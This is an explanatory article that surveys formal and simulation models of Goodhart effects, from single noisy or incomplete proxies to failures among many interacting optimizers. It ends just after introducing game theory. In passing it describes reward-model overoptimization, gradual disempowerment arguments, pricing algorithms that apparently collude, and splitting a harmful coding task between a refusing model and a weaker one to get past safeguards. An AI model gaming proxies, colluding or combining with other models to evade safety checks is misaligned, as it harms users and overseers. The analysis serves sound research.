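# Formal and simulation models of Goodhart effects among many interacting optimizers

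## What is a Goodhart effect, and how does it grow with the strength of one optimizer?

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a measure weakens or reverses its link to what it was meant to track. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Common examples are test scores in schools, citation counts in science and GDP in economic policy.

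*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) describes a university department that wants successful research and counts publications. Successful research is the *goal*, what people want from the system. The publication count is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity used in its place. An *optimizer* is anything that pushes the proxy upward, such as a researcher who splits one paper into three, a hiring committee that picks the candidate with the longest publication list, or a computer program. It need not intend to raise the proxy, since a committee can raise the count just by selecting candidates. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the optimizer pushes, in effort spent or options searched, so picking the top candidate out of a thousand applies more pressure than picking the top one out of ten. *Unmeasured features* are those that matter to the goal but do not enter the proxy, such as originality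 and significance.

Chasing publications can cause *distortion*, *net harm* or both, and the difference matters. Suppose the department's research is worth 50 today and could reach 80 with the same staff and money. If it is worth 60 after some years of this, the distortion is 20, the gap between what the research is worth and the best it could have been. There is no net harm, because 60 is still better than 50. If the research were worth only 40, there would be both.

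People use proxies because goals take a lot of effort to check. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of judging whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or accurate, which takes a careful human. The company therefore trains a reward model to predict the human's preferences, then optimizes against those predictions while trying not to optimize too hard. Most of the mathematics below is about how much optimization is too much.

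### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted Goodhart effects by the mechanism that separates proxy from goal.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest score also favors positive errors, so the winner's goal value is usually lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The tallest candidates probably play better than average, but the best player available is probably someone shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

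*Extremal* effects appear when selection reaches proxy values at which nobody has checked the proxy's relation to the goal. For example, wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who learns the rule near the ground and then picks the highest available site ends up where the rule no longer holds. The relation can change abruptly, which makes this effect harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

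*Causal* effects arise when the optimizer changes the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever made the proxy and goal move together. For example, informative answers tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model could therefore learn to reward length, so that optimizing against it would make answers longer but no better.

*Adversarial* effects need a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to kill, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

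*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of Garrabrant's earlier version of this list, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that regressional effects hardly seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some force. The adversarial category includes nearly everything a second party can do, and failures among several optimizers, each with its own metric, need finer divisions. Noise by itself does less damage than its place at the top of the list suggests.

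### The worry about many modest optimizers

Interest in the combined effect of many optimizers comes largely from informal arguments about AI. In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but helps less with what they want, such as fewer crimes. He argued that as firms and agencies use better tools to pursue their own measures, this pursuit gradually comes to determine society's direction. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human participation. As AI replaces people, they could serve those interests less well, even if no single AI system seizes power.

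The claim, in a form a model could test, is that many modest optimizers of measurable proxies could together displace human intentions, even if none could do so alone. To judge whether many weak optimizers match one strong one, we first need to know what one strong optimizer does. The formal literature has two answers, one for noisy proxies and one for incomplete proxies.

### Noise, and how far its tails reach

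In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a simple proxy, M = G + ξ, where G is an option's goal value and ξ is an error. For most of the paper, they assume that ξ is independent of G. The optimizer keeps only the options whose M exceeds a threshold m, so raising m increases the optimization pressure. They ask what the average G of the remaining options is, and whether M still carries information about G among them.

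The answer depends on the error's tail, which is how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose a good option has G = 1 and a bad one has G = 0. The good option survives if its error exceeds m − 1, and the bad one survives if its error exceeds m. The table gives the ratio of their survival probabilities for three kinds of error: a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error whose chance of exceeding x falls as x^−2.5.

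| Threshold m | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With thin-tailed normal errors, a slightly larger positive error is much rarer, so a one-unit advantage in G matters more as the threshold rises. The average goal value of the survivors therefore keeps rising, but the correlation between M and G among them weakens, because their M values cluster just above the threshold and the small remaining differences are poor evidence about G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the weakening becomes a problem roughly when the optimizer keeps one option in 5 × 10^21, and hardly anyone selects that strongly.

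Exponential errors give the good option the same advantage at every threshold. When the goal has an upper limit, extra pressure helps at first and then has no effect. The average goal value levels off, and the correlation drops to exactly zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

When errors follow a power law, which has heavy tails, the good option's advantage disappears as the threshold rises. At a high enough threshold, every option that passes does so because of a very large error, and a bad option is about as likely to have one as a good option. The average goal value rises at first, then falls sharply, and ends at the level that random selection would give.

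As the correlation between score and true value falls, it becomes negative, so a higher score is a sign of a worse option among those that pass the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law. It happens because power-law errors that exceed a given level do so by an average amount proportional to that level. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so on average it also exceeds the threshold by more.

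This can start even when selection is weak. For a limited goal and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how small a fraction of the options one can safely keep. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one can safely select about the top 49 percent, and with 0.99, about the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which many real proxies that people regard as good would not reach.

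If the goal also has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, extreme scores come mostly from extremely good options. The correlation between proxy and goal among the options the optimizer keeps then approaches 1, so the proxy improves as selection gets stronger. When the error's tail is heavier, the correlation becomes negative, but this may happen only under very strong selection. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the correlation becomes negative only once the optimizer keeps about one option in four million.

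None of these cases involves net harm, however. When the error is independent of the goal value, options with higher goal values are at least as likely to pass the threshold as those with lower ones, so the average goal value of the selected options cannot fall below that of the whole pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe optimization as becoming harmful to the goal, which is true compared with stopping at the peak, but the worst outcome compared with not optimizing at all is wasted effort.

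### When the error depends on the goal

A noisy proxy does real harm only if the distribution of its error depends on the goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, so the usual checks for bias and spread would not detect a problem. Only the tail differs, and it is thicker for worse options. As the threshold rises, the worst options make up more and more of those that pass, because huge errors are most common among them, and the average goal value falls without limit.

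They also use a small simulation to show how dependence might arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift toward whatever the user has already consumed. The goal and the measure both score the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds and differ in one parameter, which makes the measure underestimate how strongly past content influences the user. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of candidate algorithms. But among 100,000 candidates, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this only suggestive. The simulation is a toy with hand-picked numbers, but the feature that causes the failure, an algorithm that changes its user, is common.

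*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and works through two cases. It also defines its terms more precisely: a Goodhart effect is benign if the correlation fades while the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. Under these definitions, the independent power-law case that the 2024 paper called strong is weak.

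In their thin-tailed case, goal and error are jointly normal. Write a for the goal's variance, b for the error's variance and c for the covariance between them. For large thresholds the survivors' average goal value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error, the multiplier is positive, so the goal rises with the proxy and the covariance affects only the rate. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each unit of proxy brings 0.8 units of goal if the goal and error are independent, about 0.70 if c = 0.3, and about 1.08 if c = −0.3. The last figure exceeds 1 because a negative covariance makes the proxy understate good options, so a high score requires an even higher goal value. If the error varies more than the goal, a + c can be negative, and then raising the proxy lowers the goal even with thin tails. But the proxy and goal would then be negatively correlated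 even before optimization, so nobody would have chosen that proxy.

The heavy-tailed case is worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the goal follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and tie the error to it so that options with a tiny goal value produce the largest errors. The average goal value of the options that pass the threshold m then shrinks roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where η sets the error's scale and b (now a different quantity) is larger for lighter tails. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 10 reduces the average from 1 to about 0.01, and with b = 4 to about 0.001, so selection does net harm. Unlike in the independent case, the lighter tail does more damage, because a huge error then requires an even smaller goal value. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing how error and goal depend on each other, as well as their tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi give only one such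 example, and they leave open the case where goal and error both have heavy tails and depend on each other.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between what developers intend and what they specify is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This second claim seems right, since the breaking point depends on the far tails, which have not yet been observed. The claim about the default is harder to accept. Independent errors, however heavy their tails, at worst return the goal to its starting level, so outright harm requires a particular kind of dependence. The theorems prove that such dependence is possible but give no estimate of how common it is. Settling the question would take empirical work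 on the tails of actual metrics, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call for.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

A publication count measures one part of research quality fairly exactly, rather than measuring all of it with noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models proxies of this kind, and its results do not depend on chance.

In this model, a state of the world is a list of L features, and people want more of each. The goal is a utility function that assigns a value to each combination of features. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if its value under a cost function, which rises with every feature, is within the budget. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and the optimizer moves the world, by any path, toward the feasible state where the proxy is highest.

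Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every unmeasured feature is at its floor in that state. Suppose some unmeasured feature were above its floor. The optimizer could lower it slightly, which would free resources without lowering the proxy, and then use those resources on a measured feature, which would raise the proxy. So the state did not maximize the proxy, and the process would not have ended there.

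The proof depends on competition for a common budget. If originality required none of the department's resources, or if original work made further papers easier to write, cutting it would free no resources and the proof would fail. The theorem also describes only complete optimization and does not give a rate, so an optimizer that stops early or runs out of power may never come near the floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The budget represents the user's limited attention and screen space. The designers use revenue and engagement quality as the proxy because these are easier to measure. Overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls. Using any other two of the four features as the proxy also eventually leads to a loss.

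In Neth's two-feature example, x is happiness, y is beauty, and utility is x + y. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Splitting the budget evenly gives the highest utility, about 6.64, at x = y ≈ 3.32. If beauty is hard to measure and the optimizer maximizes x alone, it ends with y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and utility are both about 4.25.

Utility falls by about 1.75 from a start at (3, 3), where it is 6, and rises by about 0.25 from a start at (2, 2), where it is 4. The distortion is about 2.4 in both cases, because they share the same end state and the same best state. Neth calls the loss measured from the best feasible state "ideal proxy loss" and the loss measured from the status quo "actual proxy loss".

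Suppose the optimizer starts at (3, 3) and first uses the budget left unspent there. Happiness rises from 3 to about 3.58 with beauty unchanged, and utility rises to about 6.58, very close to the best possible. After that, each further gain in happiness requires a larger sacrifice of beauty. At (4, 2), utility is back to 6. Most of the harm comes at the very end, when the optimizer gives up the last two units of beauty to raise the proxy, happiness, by only a quarter of a unit.

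### When does one optimizer leave things worse than it found them?

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, the theorem about floors does not by itself show that proxy optimization is bad. They add a second theorem about a condition that Neth labels Compactness. The condition is that, for every utility level, the states that are at least that good and that the budget permits, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either outside the budget or worse than the chosen level. The theorem states that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy and every utility level, a low enough floor on an unmeasured feature guarantees that optimization ends below that level.

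One of Neth's two objections is that the theorem's conclusion depends on how low each attribute can fall. In the happiness and beauty example, Compactness holds, yet the optimizer that starts from (2, 2) slightly increases utility because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the same optimizer would gain another 0.07 of happiness and reduce utility to about −5.7. So the theorem shows that optimizing the proxy would be disastrous if things could get bad enough, but it doesn't show whether they can.

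Neth also objects that Compactness excludes reasonable utility functions, namely all those with a lower bound. Every feasible state has utility at or above that bound, including states with features that approach minus infinity, so the set of such states is unbounded. The problem can still occur with these functions. Neth maps the utility x + y into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that preserves the ranking of states. Compactness now fails, but the optimizer still ends up in the same poor corner. Together, the two objections show that Compactness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a loss.

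He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest utility keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its floor. Combined with the theorem about floors, it guarantees distortion, since the state that maximizes the proxy cannot then be the best one. *Actual Balance*, which is more demanding, holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. It guarantees net harm in the long run. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, because the best state has a lot of beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth more than the 4.25 maximum for states without beauty. It fails at (2, 2), because some state without beauty is at least as good.

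The replacements also rely less on goals having numerical values. Compactness is preserved only under changes to the scale and zero point of those values. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states by how good they are, and that ranking may have gaps. Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

The first theorem establishes that optimization drives every unmeasured feature to its floor. Actual Balance is the condition that having a certain feature at its floor is worse than the present, so, given the theorem, assuming it nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion. The substantive question is then whether the condition holds in a given case. Neth defends it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, since there is usually some reason for the way things are, and no number of extra papers would make up for research with no significance at all. This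 defense is persuasive for a functioning department, but much less so for a starting point as poor as (2, 2) or for an institution that already neglects whatever its metric leaves out.

The model allows two remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer holds every unmeasured feature constant, a suitable proxy can rise only when utility does. They also let a human replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the features that currently yield the most utility per unit of cost. This brings steady improvement for a while, provided that the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the human. Neth replies that both remedies require people to track features and the value of changing them, and that the difficulty of doing so was the reason for using a proxy. He prefers the cruder policy of optimizing while watching the results, and stopping when they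 get worse. But people may not be able to tell whether the optimizer is helping, because its effects can arrive late and utility can fall for unrelated reasons, including what other agents are doing.

The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* tries to build a model in which optimizing a proxy does net harm, and finds that the attempt often fails. Adding unrelated noise to the goal does not work, for much the reason given above. The essay then turns to the story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails, and that made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The count is a good guide to how many machines to run, because machines affect value only through the count, but it misleads managers about the shape of the mould, which affects both count and size.

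Even so, if a factory starts with a random mould, pushing it to make more nails would probably do no harm at first. Its nails are as likely to be too big as too small, and if they are giant and useless, a smaller mould improves both number and size. Harm becomes likely once the factory has made all the easy improvements and any gain on one measure worsens another, a state economists call Pareto-optimal. The essay argues that most real systems are roughly Pareto-optimal, since people seldom argue about changes that have no downside. Pushing up one number then has to damage something else, although the overall result may still improve for a time if, for example, a perfectionist factory had been making too few nails.

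Neth's example supports this. Every state that uses the whole budget, apart from the two corners where one feature is zero, has a utility above 4.25, so an optimizer that starts from any of them and fully maximizes happiness leaves the world worse off. Starting from (3, 3) also ends in net harm, even though that state does not use the whole budget, so a start without slack is not strictly necessary for net harm. The outcome depends on how much value the starting state already has in the features that the proxy ignores, and on whether the optimizer is strong enough to remove all of it.

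## In what ways can several optimizers spoil one another's results?

When several optimizers act on the same system, one of them can do badly because of the others, even if its proxy would have worked well had it acted alone. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) sorted such failures into five kinds, building on the four single-optimizer mechanisms that he and Garrabrant described the year before.

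By his definition, a multi-agent failure occurs when an optimizer that can do well in some circumstances acts in a way that hurts its own results, because of what at least one other optimizer does. Nobody has to intend the harm, but it must fall on the optimizer itself, so two firms that both prosper at their customers' expense have not failed in this sense.

Two of the five kinds of failure are accidents. In *accidental steering*, several optimizers together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. In *coordination failure*, optimizers with compatible goals interfere with each other. In the other three kinds, an opponent may exploit gaps in the victim's model of the world (*adversarial optimization*), give the victim false or selective data (*input spoofing and filtering*), or tamper with the system the victim runs on (*goal co-option*).

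Manheim traces all five to the simplified picture that every optimizer has of its surroundings, because other optimizers are especially hard to simplify. His example is two-player Texas Hold'em poker, in which the cards can fall in about 3 trillion ways. Even a restricted form of betting, where each player has to interpret what the other does, raises the number of situations to about 10^18, roughly as many as four players would face without betting.

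### Pushes that are harmless one at a time

Manheim gives two toy models of accidental steering. In the first, *group overoptimization*, several optimizers push on a proxy M. Each can raise it by less than some limit a, but their combined pushes exceed a. Up to the limit the proxy equals the goal G, and beyond it the relation reverses. Without his subscripts, the formulas are

M = G, if M ≤ a

M = M(a) − G, if M > a.

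If M(a) is the proxy's value at the limit, which is a, then the goal beyond the limit is G = a − M.

Suppose twenty optimizers can each add 1 to a shared total that has a limit of 10. None could cross the limit alone, and none sees the total. Each has learned, correctly, that adding 1 improves the goal by 1 when no other optimizer is adding anything. So all twenty add 1, and the total reaches 20, twice the limit.

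How bad this is depends on how the formula behaves at the limit. Manheim describes a change of direction there, but his formula also makes the goal drop suddenly, from 10 to −1, when the total goes from 10 to 11. A smooth reversal, G = 2a − M, would take the goal from 10 to 9. After twenty pushes, the smooth version returns the goal to its starting value of 0, so there is a distortion of 10 but no net harm, while the version with the drop leaves the goal at −10.

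In the second model, *catastrophic threshold failure*, each optimizer i has a variable of its own, x_i, and its proxy is just that variable. The goal, which they all share, depends on the sum:

G = a + Σx_i, if Σx_i ≤ T

G = a − Σx_i, if Σx_i > T.

Here a is the goal's starting value and T is the threshold. The table gives the goal's value in the twenty-optimizer case for both models and for the smooth reversal, with a starting value of 0 and a limit or threshold of 10.

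| Optimizers that have pushed | Smooth reversal | Group overoptimization | Catastrophic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| 15 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 20 | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The two models differ mainly in what an optimizer could find out. If all the optimizers push on one common proxy, a careful one could in principle infer their combined push from it and stop. In the catastrophic threshold model, each optimizer that pushes sees its own proxy go from 0 to 1, whether the goal is at 10 or at −20. Manheim stresses that these optimizers are collaborating, so they would willingly stop if they knew they were harming the goal.

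Each of the twenty optimizers would pass if tested alone. Capping each one's strength would help, but the safe cap depends on how many there are, falling from 0.5 each for twenty to 0.25 each for forty. Similarly, Manheim thinks *satisficing*, which means settling for a good enough option instead of the best one, can prevent accidental overoptimization but does not protect against system-wide failures that come from interaction.

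Developers still normally test AI systems one at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* looks at system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, and finds only one multi-agent evaluation, apart from some basic tests in one Anthropic system card.

The toy models assume that all the optimizers push in the same direction. If each of the twenty added or subtracted 1 at random, the total would exceed 10 in only about 6 cases out of 1,000. So the twenty are as dangerous as one optimizer of strength 20 only if something pushes them in the same direction, such as a common proxy or a common incentive. Manheim also expects uncoordinated optimizers to look for factors that nobody else is working on yet, because these are easier and more rewarding to change. That would spread the pressure out, but it would be reassuring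 only if the factors are separate and don't draw on the same stock.

His main example is overfishing. Each group watches the fish in its own waters, and the population collapses once the combined catch across regions passes a threshold. He also cites Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of declining research methods as another example.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) describes how the biologist Michael Eisen came across an out-of-print book about flies on sale on Amazon for more than $1 million. Two sellers were setting their prices by formula. According to Eisen's blog post, quoted by Adweek, one seller set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then raised its own to 1.270589 times the first seller's new price.

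The price therefore grew by a factor of about 1.268 a day, doubling roughly every three days. At that rate, a $100 book would take 52 days to reach the actual peak of $23,698,655.93. Given the first seller's small discount, any markup above about 0.17 percent by the second seller would have made the price rise without limit.

Manheim uses the case to show, correctly, that very simple programs can cause runaway behavior, but it is a poor illustration of the catastrophic threshold model. The trouble came from each price feeding into the other, which has little to do with small contributions adding up, and there was no threshold or shared goal. Each program simply multiplied the other's price and did not search for a better one.

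### Bidding against allies

Manheim models coordination failure with several optimizers that bid for a fixed resource. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid, c_i / Σc. Funds are limited, so whatever an optimizer spends on bidding it can't spend on using its share. Each aims to maximize the total value that all of them get from the resource, but only using the resource creates value, since bidding just redistributes it.

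Suppose two labs each have 10 units of money and bid for time on a telescope. A lab's output is its share of the time multiplied by the money it has left. If both bid 1, each gets half the time and has 9 left, so their joint output is 9. If both bid 5, each still gets half the time but has 5 left, so their joint output is 5.

The formulas do not explain why labs that care about joint output would bid 5, because they contain goals but no proxies. As written, the model is about waste in general, not a Goodhart effect. But a proxy is easy to add. Suppose each lab judges itself by its own output, which is 4.5 when both bid 1. If one lab raises its bid to 2, it gets two thirds of the time and its output rises to 5.33, while the other lab's falls to 3. The first lab's proxy has improved, but joint output has dropped from 9 to 8.33.

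If the labs keep responding to each other like this, their bids settle at a third of their funds and joint output settles at about 6.7. In this example, adding more labs increases the share of funds wasted on bidding, which approaches one half.

Manheim calls the general case *unintended resource contention*. The optimizers may value different uses of the resource, so a high bid can at least give the winner some control over how it is used. A less capable optimizer can also damage its own goal by winning the resource and using it badly. In *unnecessary resource contention*, all the optimizers have the same reward function, so winning gains them nothing they would not have had anyway, but they can still overspend if they do not coordinate.

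His example is research funding. Even if every field benefits everyone, researchers with different preferences compete for a fixed pool of grant money, which takes effort away from research. He says this is sometimes enough to cause a net loss.

Manheim goes too far when he writes that coordination can in general be considered impossible, citing a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard proved that nearly every voting scheme sometimes gives a voter a reason to misstate their preferences, but labs with identical goals have no reason to misstate theirs.

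A companion essay, *Multi-Agent Overoptimization and Embedded Agent World Models*, has a better explanation. Game theorists often assume that players know one another's objectives, and according to the essay, these failures become possible when they don't. This seems right for the two labs, which may not realize that they are allies. It works less well for the catastrophic threshold, because twenty optimizers could know that they all want the same thing and still overshoot because they can't see the total.

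### When one optimizer exploits another

Adversarial optimization requires an opponent that understands the system better than its victim does. Manheim gives the example of electricity markets that set prices with a known optimization procedure. A power plant owner can use its knowledge of the procedure to schedule maintenance that moves prices in its favor, as Manheim says Enron did.

In his model of *adversarial goal poisoning*, the victim wants a high x and the opponent wants a low one. The victim sees only a noisy score for each option, but the opponent also sees how noisy each score is and steers the victim toward cases where the noise is large.

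Suppose the options' true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0, and the victim takes the best-scoring option out of 100. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the victim's choice is worth about 2.2 on average. If the opponent raises the noise's standard deviation to 3, the choice is worth about 0.8. This is still better than choosing at random, in line with the earlier result that independent noise does no net harm. To push the victim's average result below 0, the opponent also has to influence which options the victim sees.

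In *adversarial optimization theft*, the victim's proxy is M_V = G_V + X, where X is an irrelevant feature that the proxy happens to reward. The opponent sees this and chooses M_O = G_O × X as its own proxy. Across all options, this proxy is useless if X is positive as often as it is negative, because M_O then rises with the opponent's goal G_O half the time and falls as G_O rises the other half.

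But the victim favors high values of M_V, and so it mostly selects options with positive X. Among those options, a high M_O does indicate a high G_O. The victim's own selection has made the opponent's proxy work, and stronger selection makes it work better. (Manheim allows X to have any average, but the opponent's proxy starts out uncorrelated with its goal only if that average is zero.)

In input spoofing, the opponent corrupts the victim's evidence without changing how the victim reasons. Fake reviews are a familiar example. In financial markets, a trader can post orders and quickly cancel them to create a false impression of demand. Manheim classifies tricks that use genuine trades as adversarial optimization instead, because those trades really change the price and the victim misreads the reason.

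Filtering can distort a measure even when all the data are true. Suppose 60 of a restaurant's customers are satisfied and 40 are not. If the owner talks 30 of the unhappy ones out of posting a review, the share of positive reviews rises from 60 percent to 86 percent, even though every review is honest.

Goal co-option is the most direct method. An opponent that controls the victim's computer can rewrite its reward function, alter the data or labels it learns from, or intercept its output. These are real dangers, but some are barely Goodhart effects. Replacing a program's output after it has finished, for example, is an ordinary security breach, because optimization has not weakened any link between proxy and goal.

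The accidental kinds are the most relevant to whether many weak optimizers match one strong one. A single capable opponent can cause any of the deliberate kinds, but group overoptimization by definition requires many optimizers.

### Sorting by incentives

A later taxonomy, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three kinds of failure by whether people want the AI systems to cooperate and how far the systems' objectives agree.

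*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one older language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

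*Conflict* covers optimizers whose objectives only partly agree. It includes any outcome in which some of them could do better without making others worse off, such as wars, lawsuits and depleted fisheries.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose by 28 percent where two stations competed, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together.

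They add seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures: private information, network structure, selection pressures, unstable dynamics such as feedback loops, difficulty making trustworthy commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new vulnerabilities to attack. They say the list is not exhaustive and the factors can overlap.

The two schemes classify the same cases quite differently. In the table below, the placement of the labs under miscoordination and the blank for petrol stations follow from the definitions, and the other entries are taken directly from the taxonomies.

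| Case | Manheim | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing groups exhaust a shared stock | Accidental steering | Conflict |
| Labs with one goal bid against each other | Coordination failure | Miscoordination |
| Two programs drive up the price of a book | Accidental steering | Collusion, with a feedback loop |
| Petrol stations' algorithms keep prices high | None | Collusion |
| Traders mislead others about the market | Adversarial optimization or input spoofing | Conflict, with private information |

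The pricing of the book about flies fits neither scheme well. It is odd to call it collusion, because the sellers did not cooperate and a $24 million price presumably did not help sales. The feedback loop, which Hammond and colleagues mention in passing, describes the case much better than any of the main categories.

Manheim separates methods of interference that the later scheme groups together. Acting on the market, faking data and breaking into a computer call for different defenses, so knowing only that two parties are in conflict isn't enough to choose one.

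Accidental steering lumps together optimizers that share a goal and optimizers that don't. The catastrophic threshold model is about collaborators, but its main example is fishing groups, which the paper admits are usually selfish. Selfishness makes the dynamics more extreme, as the paper notes, and also changes the remedy.

Suppose a display shows the twenty optimizers their running total. If they share a goal, ten push, the others hold back, and the problem is solved. Hammond and colleagues point out that optimizers with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its plan and the rest follow, because none has a reason to lie. But suppose each optimizer gains 1 by pushing and bears only a twentieth of the damage to the group. In the smooth version of the model, its share of the damage from a push beyond the limit is then 0.05, so it pushes even though it can see the total. Hammond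 and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

Their scheme does not require proxies, which is a drawback for studying Goodhart effects. For example, fishing groups that measure their own interests perfectly can still deplete the fish stock. When many optimizers produce a bad result, some of the damage may come from the gap between proxies and goals, and some from conflict between the goals. Better metrics would reduce only the damage from proxies.

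Neither taxonomy includes estimates of how common each failure is. In 2019, Manheim called the failures seen so far minimally disruptive but thought they would inevitably get worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the later taxonomy in February 2025, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic expected a large increase in interaction between AI agents but had "a lot of uncertainty" about what it would look like at scale.

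### Is the list of five complete?

Manheim calls his list "conceptually complete" but sets several limits on it. He excludes problems that do not involve overoptimization, such as bias that a system picks up from its training data. That exclusion is reasonable enough for a list of metric failures, but the other limits are harder to reconcile with his claim of completeness.

Most of his examples involve two parties, or several parties that each mean well. He excludes cases in which an optimizer manipulates a victim through others, or in which a group coordinates to manipulate the system, and he grants that having more parties may bring new classes of failure. Hammond and colleagues describe a case of this sort, in which researchers split harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer restrictions. Either model alone produced the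 harmful code less than 3 percent of the time, but the combination did so 43 percent of the time. Neither model had to deceive or tamper with the other. The weak point was using each model's separate safety as a proxy for the safety of the pair.

He also leaves out systems whose outputs feed back into their data. His example, from the writer Cathy O'Neil, is a program that predicts where crime will occur. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the program starts by sending 60 percent of patrols to one of them. If recorded crime follows the patrols, that district will have 60 percent of the recorded crime. The new data will seem to confirm the original guess, so the program may never correct itself. If a second program learns from the same records, perhaps to set insurance premiums, the error spreads to an organization that did not cause it.

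This case does not involve spoofing, since every recorded crime took place. It could be called accidental steering, because the first program changed the system in a way that the second did not account for. But that definition is so broad that it would cover almost any unintended effect of one optimizer on another, which is partly why the list is nearly complete. Accidental steering also isn't clearly separate from coordination failure, since Manheim describes overfishing, his example of accidental steering, as a type of coordination failure.

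Finally, the toy models are not fully specified games. Manheim says that one could write the failures in game-theoretic notation, but that this would require a more complex description of the system and the interactions. In the example of the twenty optimizers, his formulas give the value of the goal for any number of pushes, but not how many optimizers will push. That depends on details he leaves out. If the optimizers share the goal, take turns and can see the goal's value, the eleventh notices that its push has made things worse and undoes it, so the total stays at 10. If the damage takes five turns to show, five more will have pushed by then, and the total will be 16. If they all move at once, the total will be 20.

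## What does game theory predict when optimizers' metrics are coupled?

Game theory models many optimizers pushing on a proxy by giving each one a payoff. It usually predicts a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of actions in which no optimizer can raise its payoff by changing its action while the others keep theirs.

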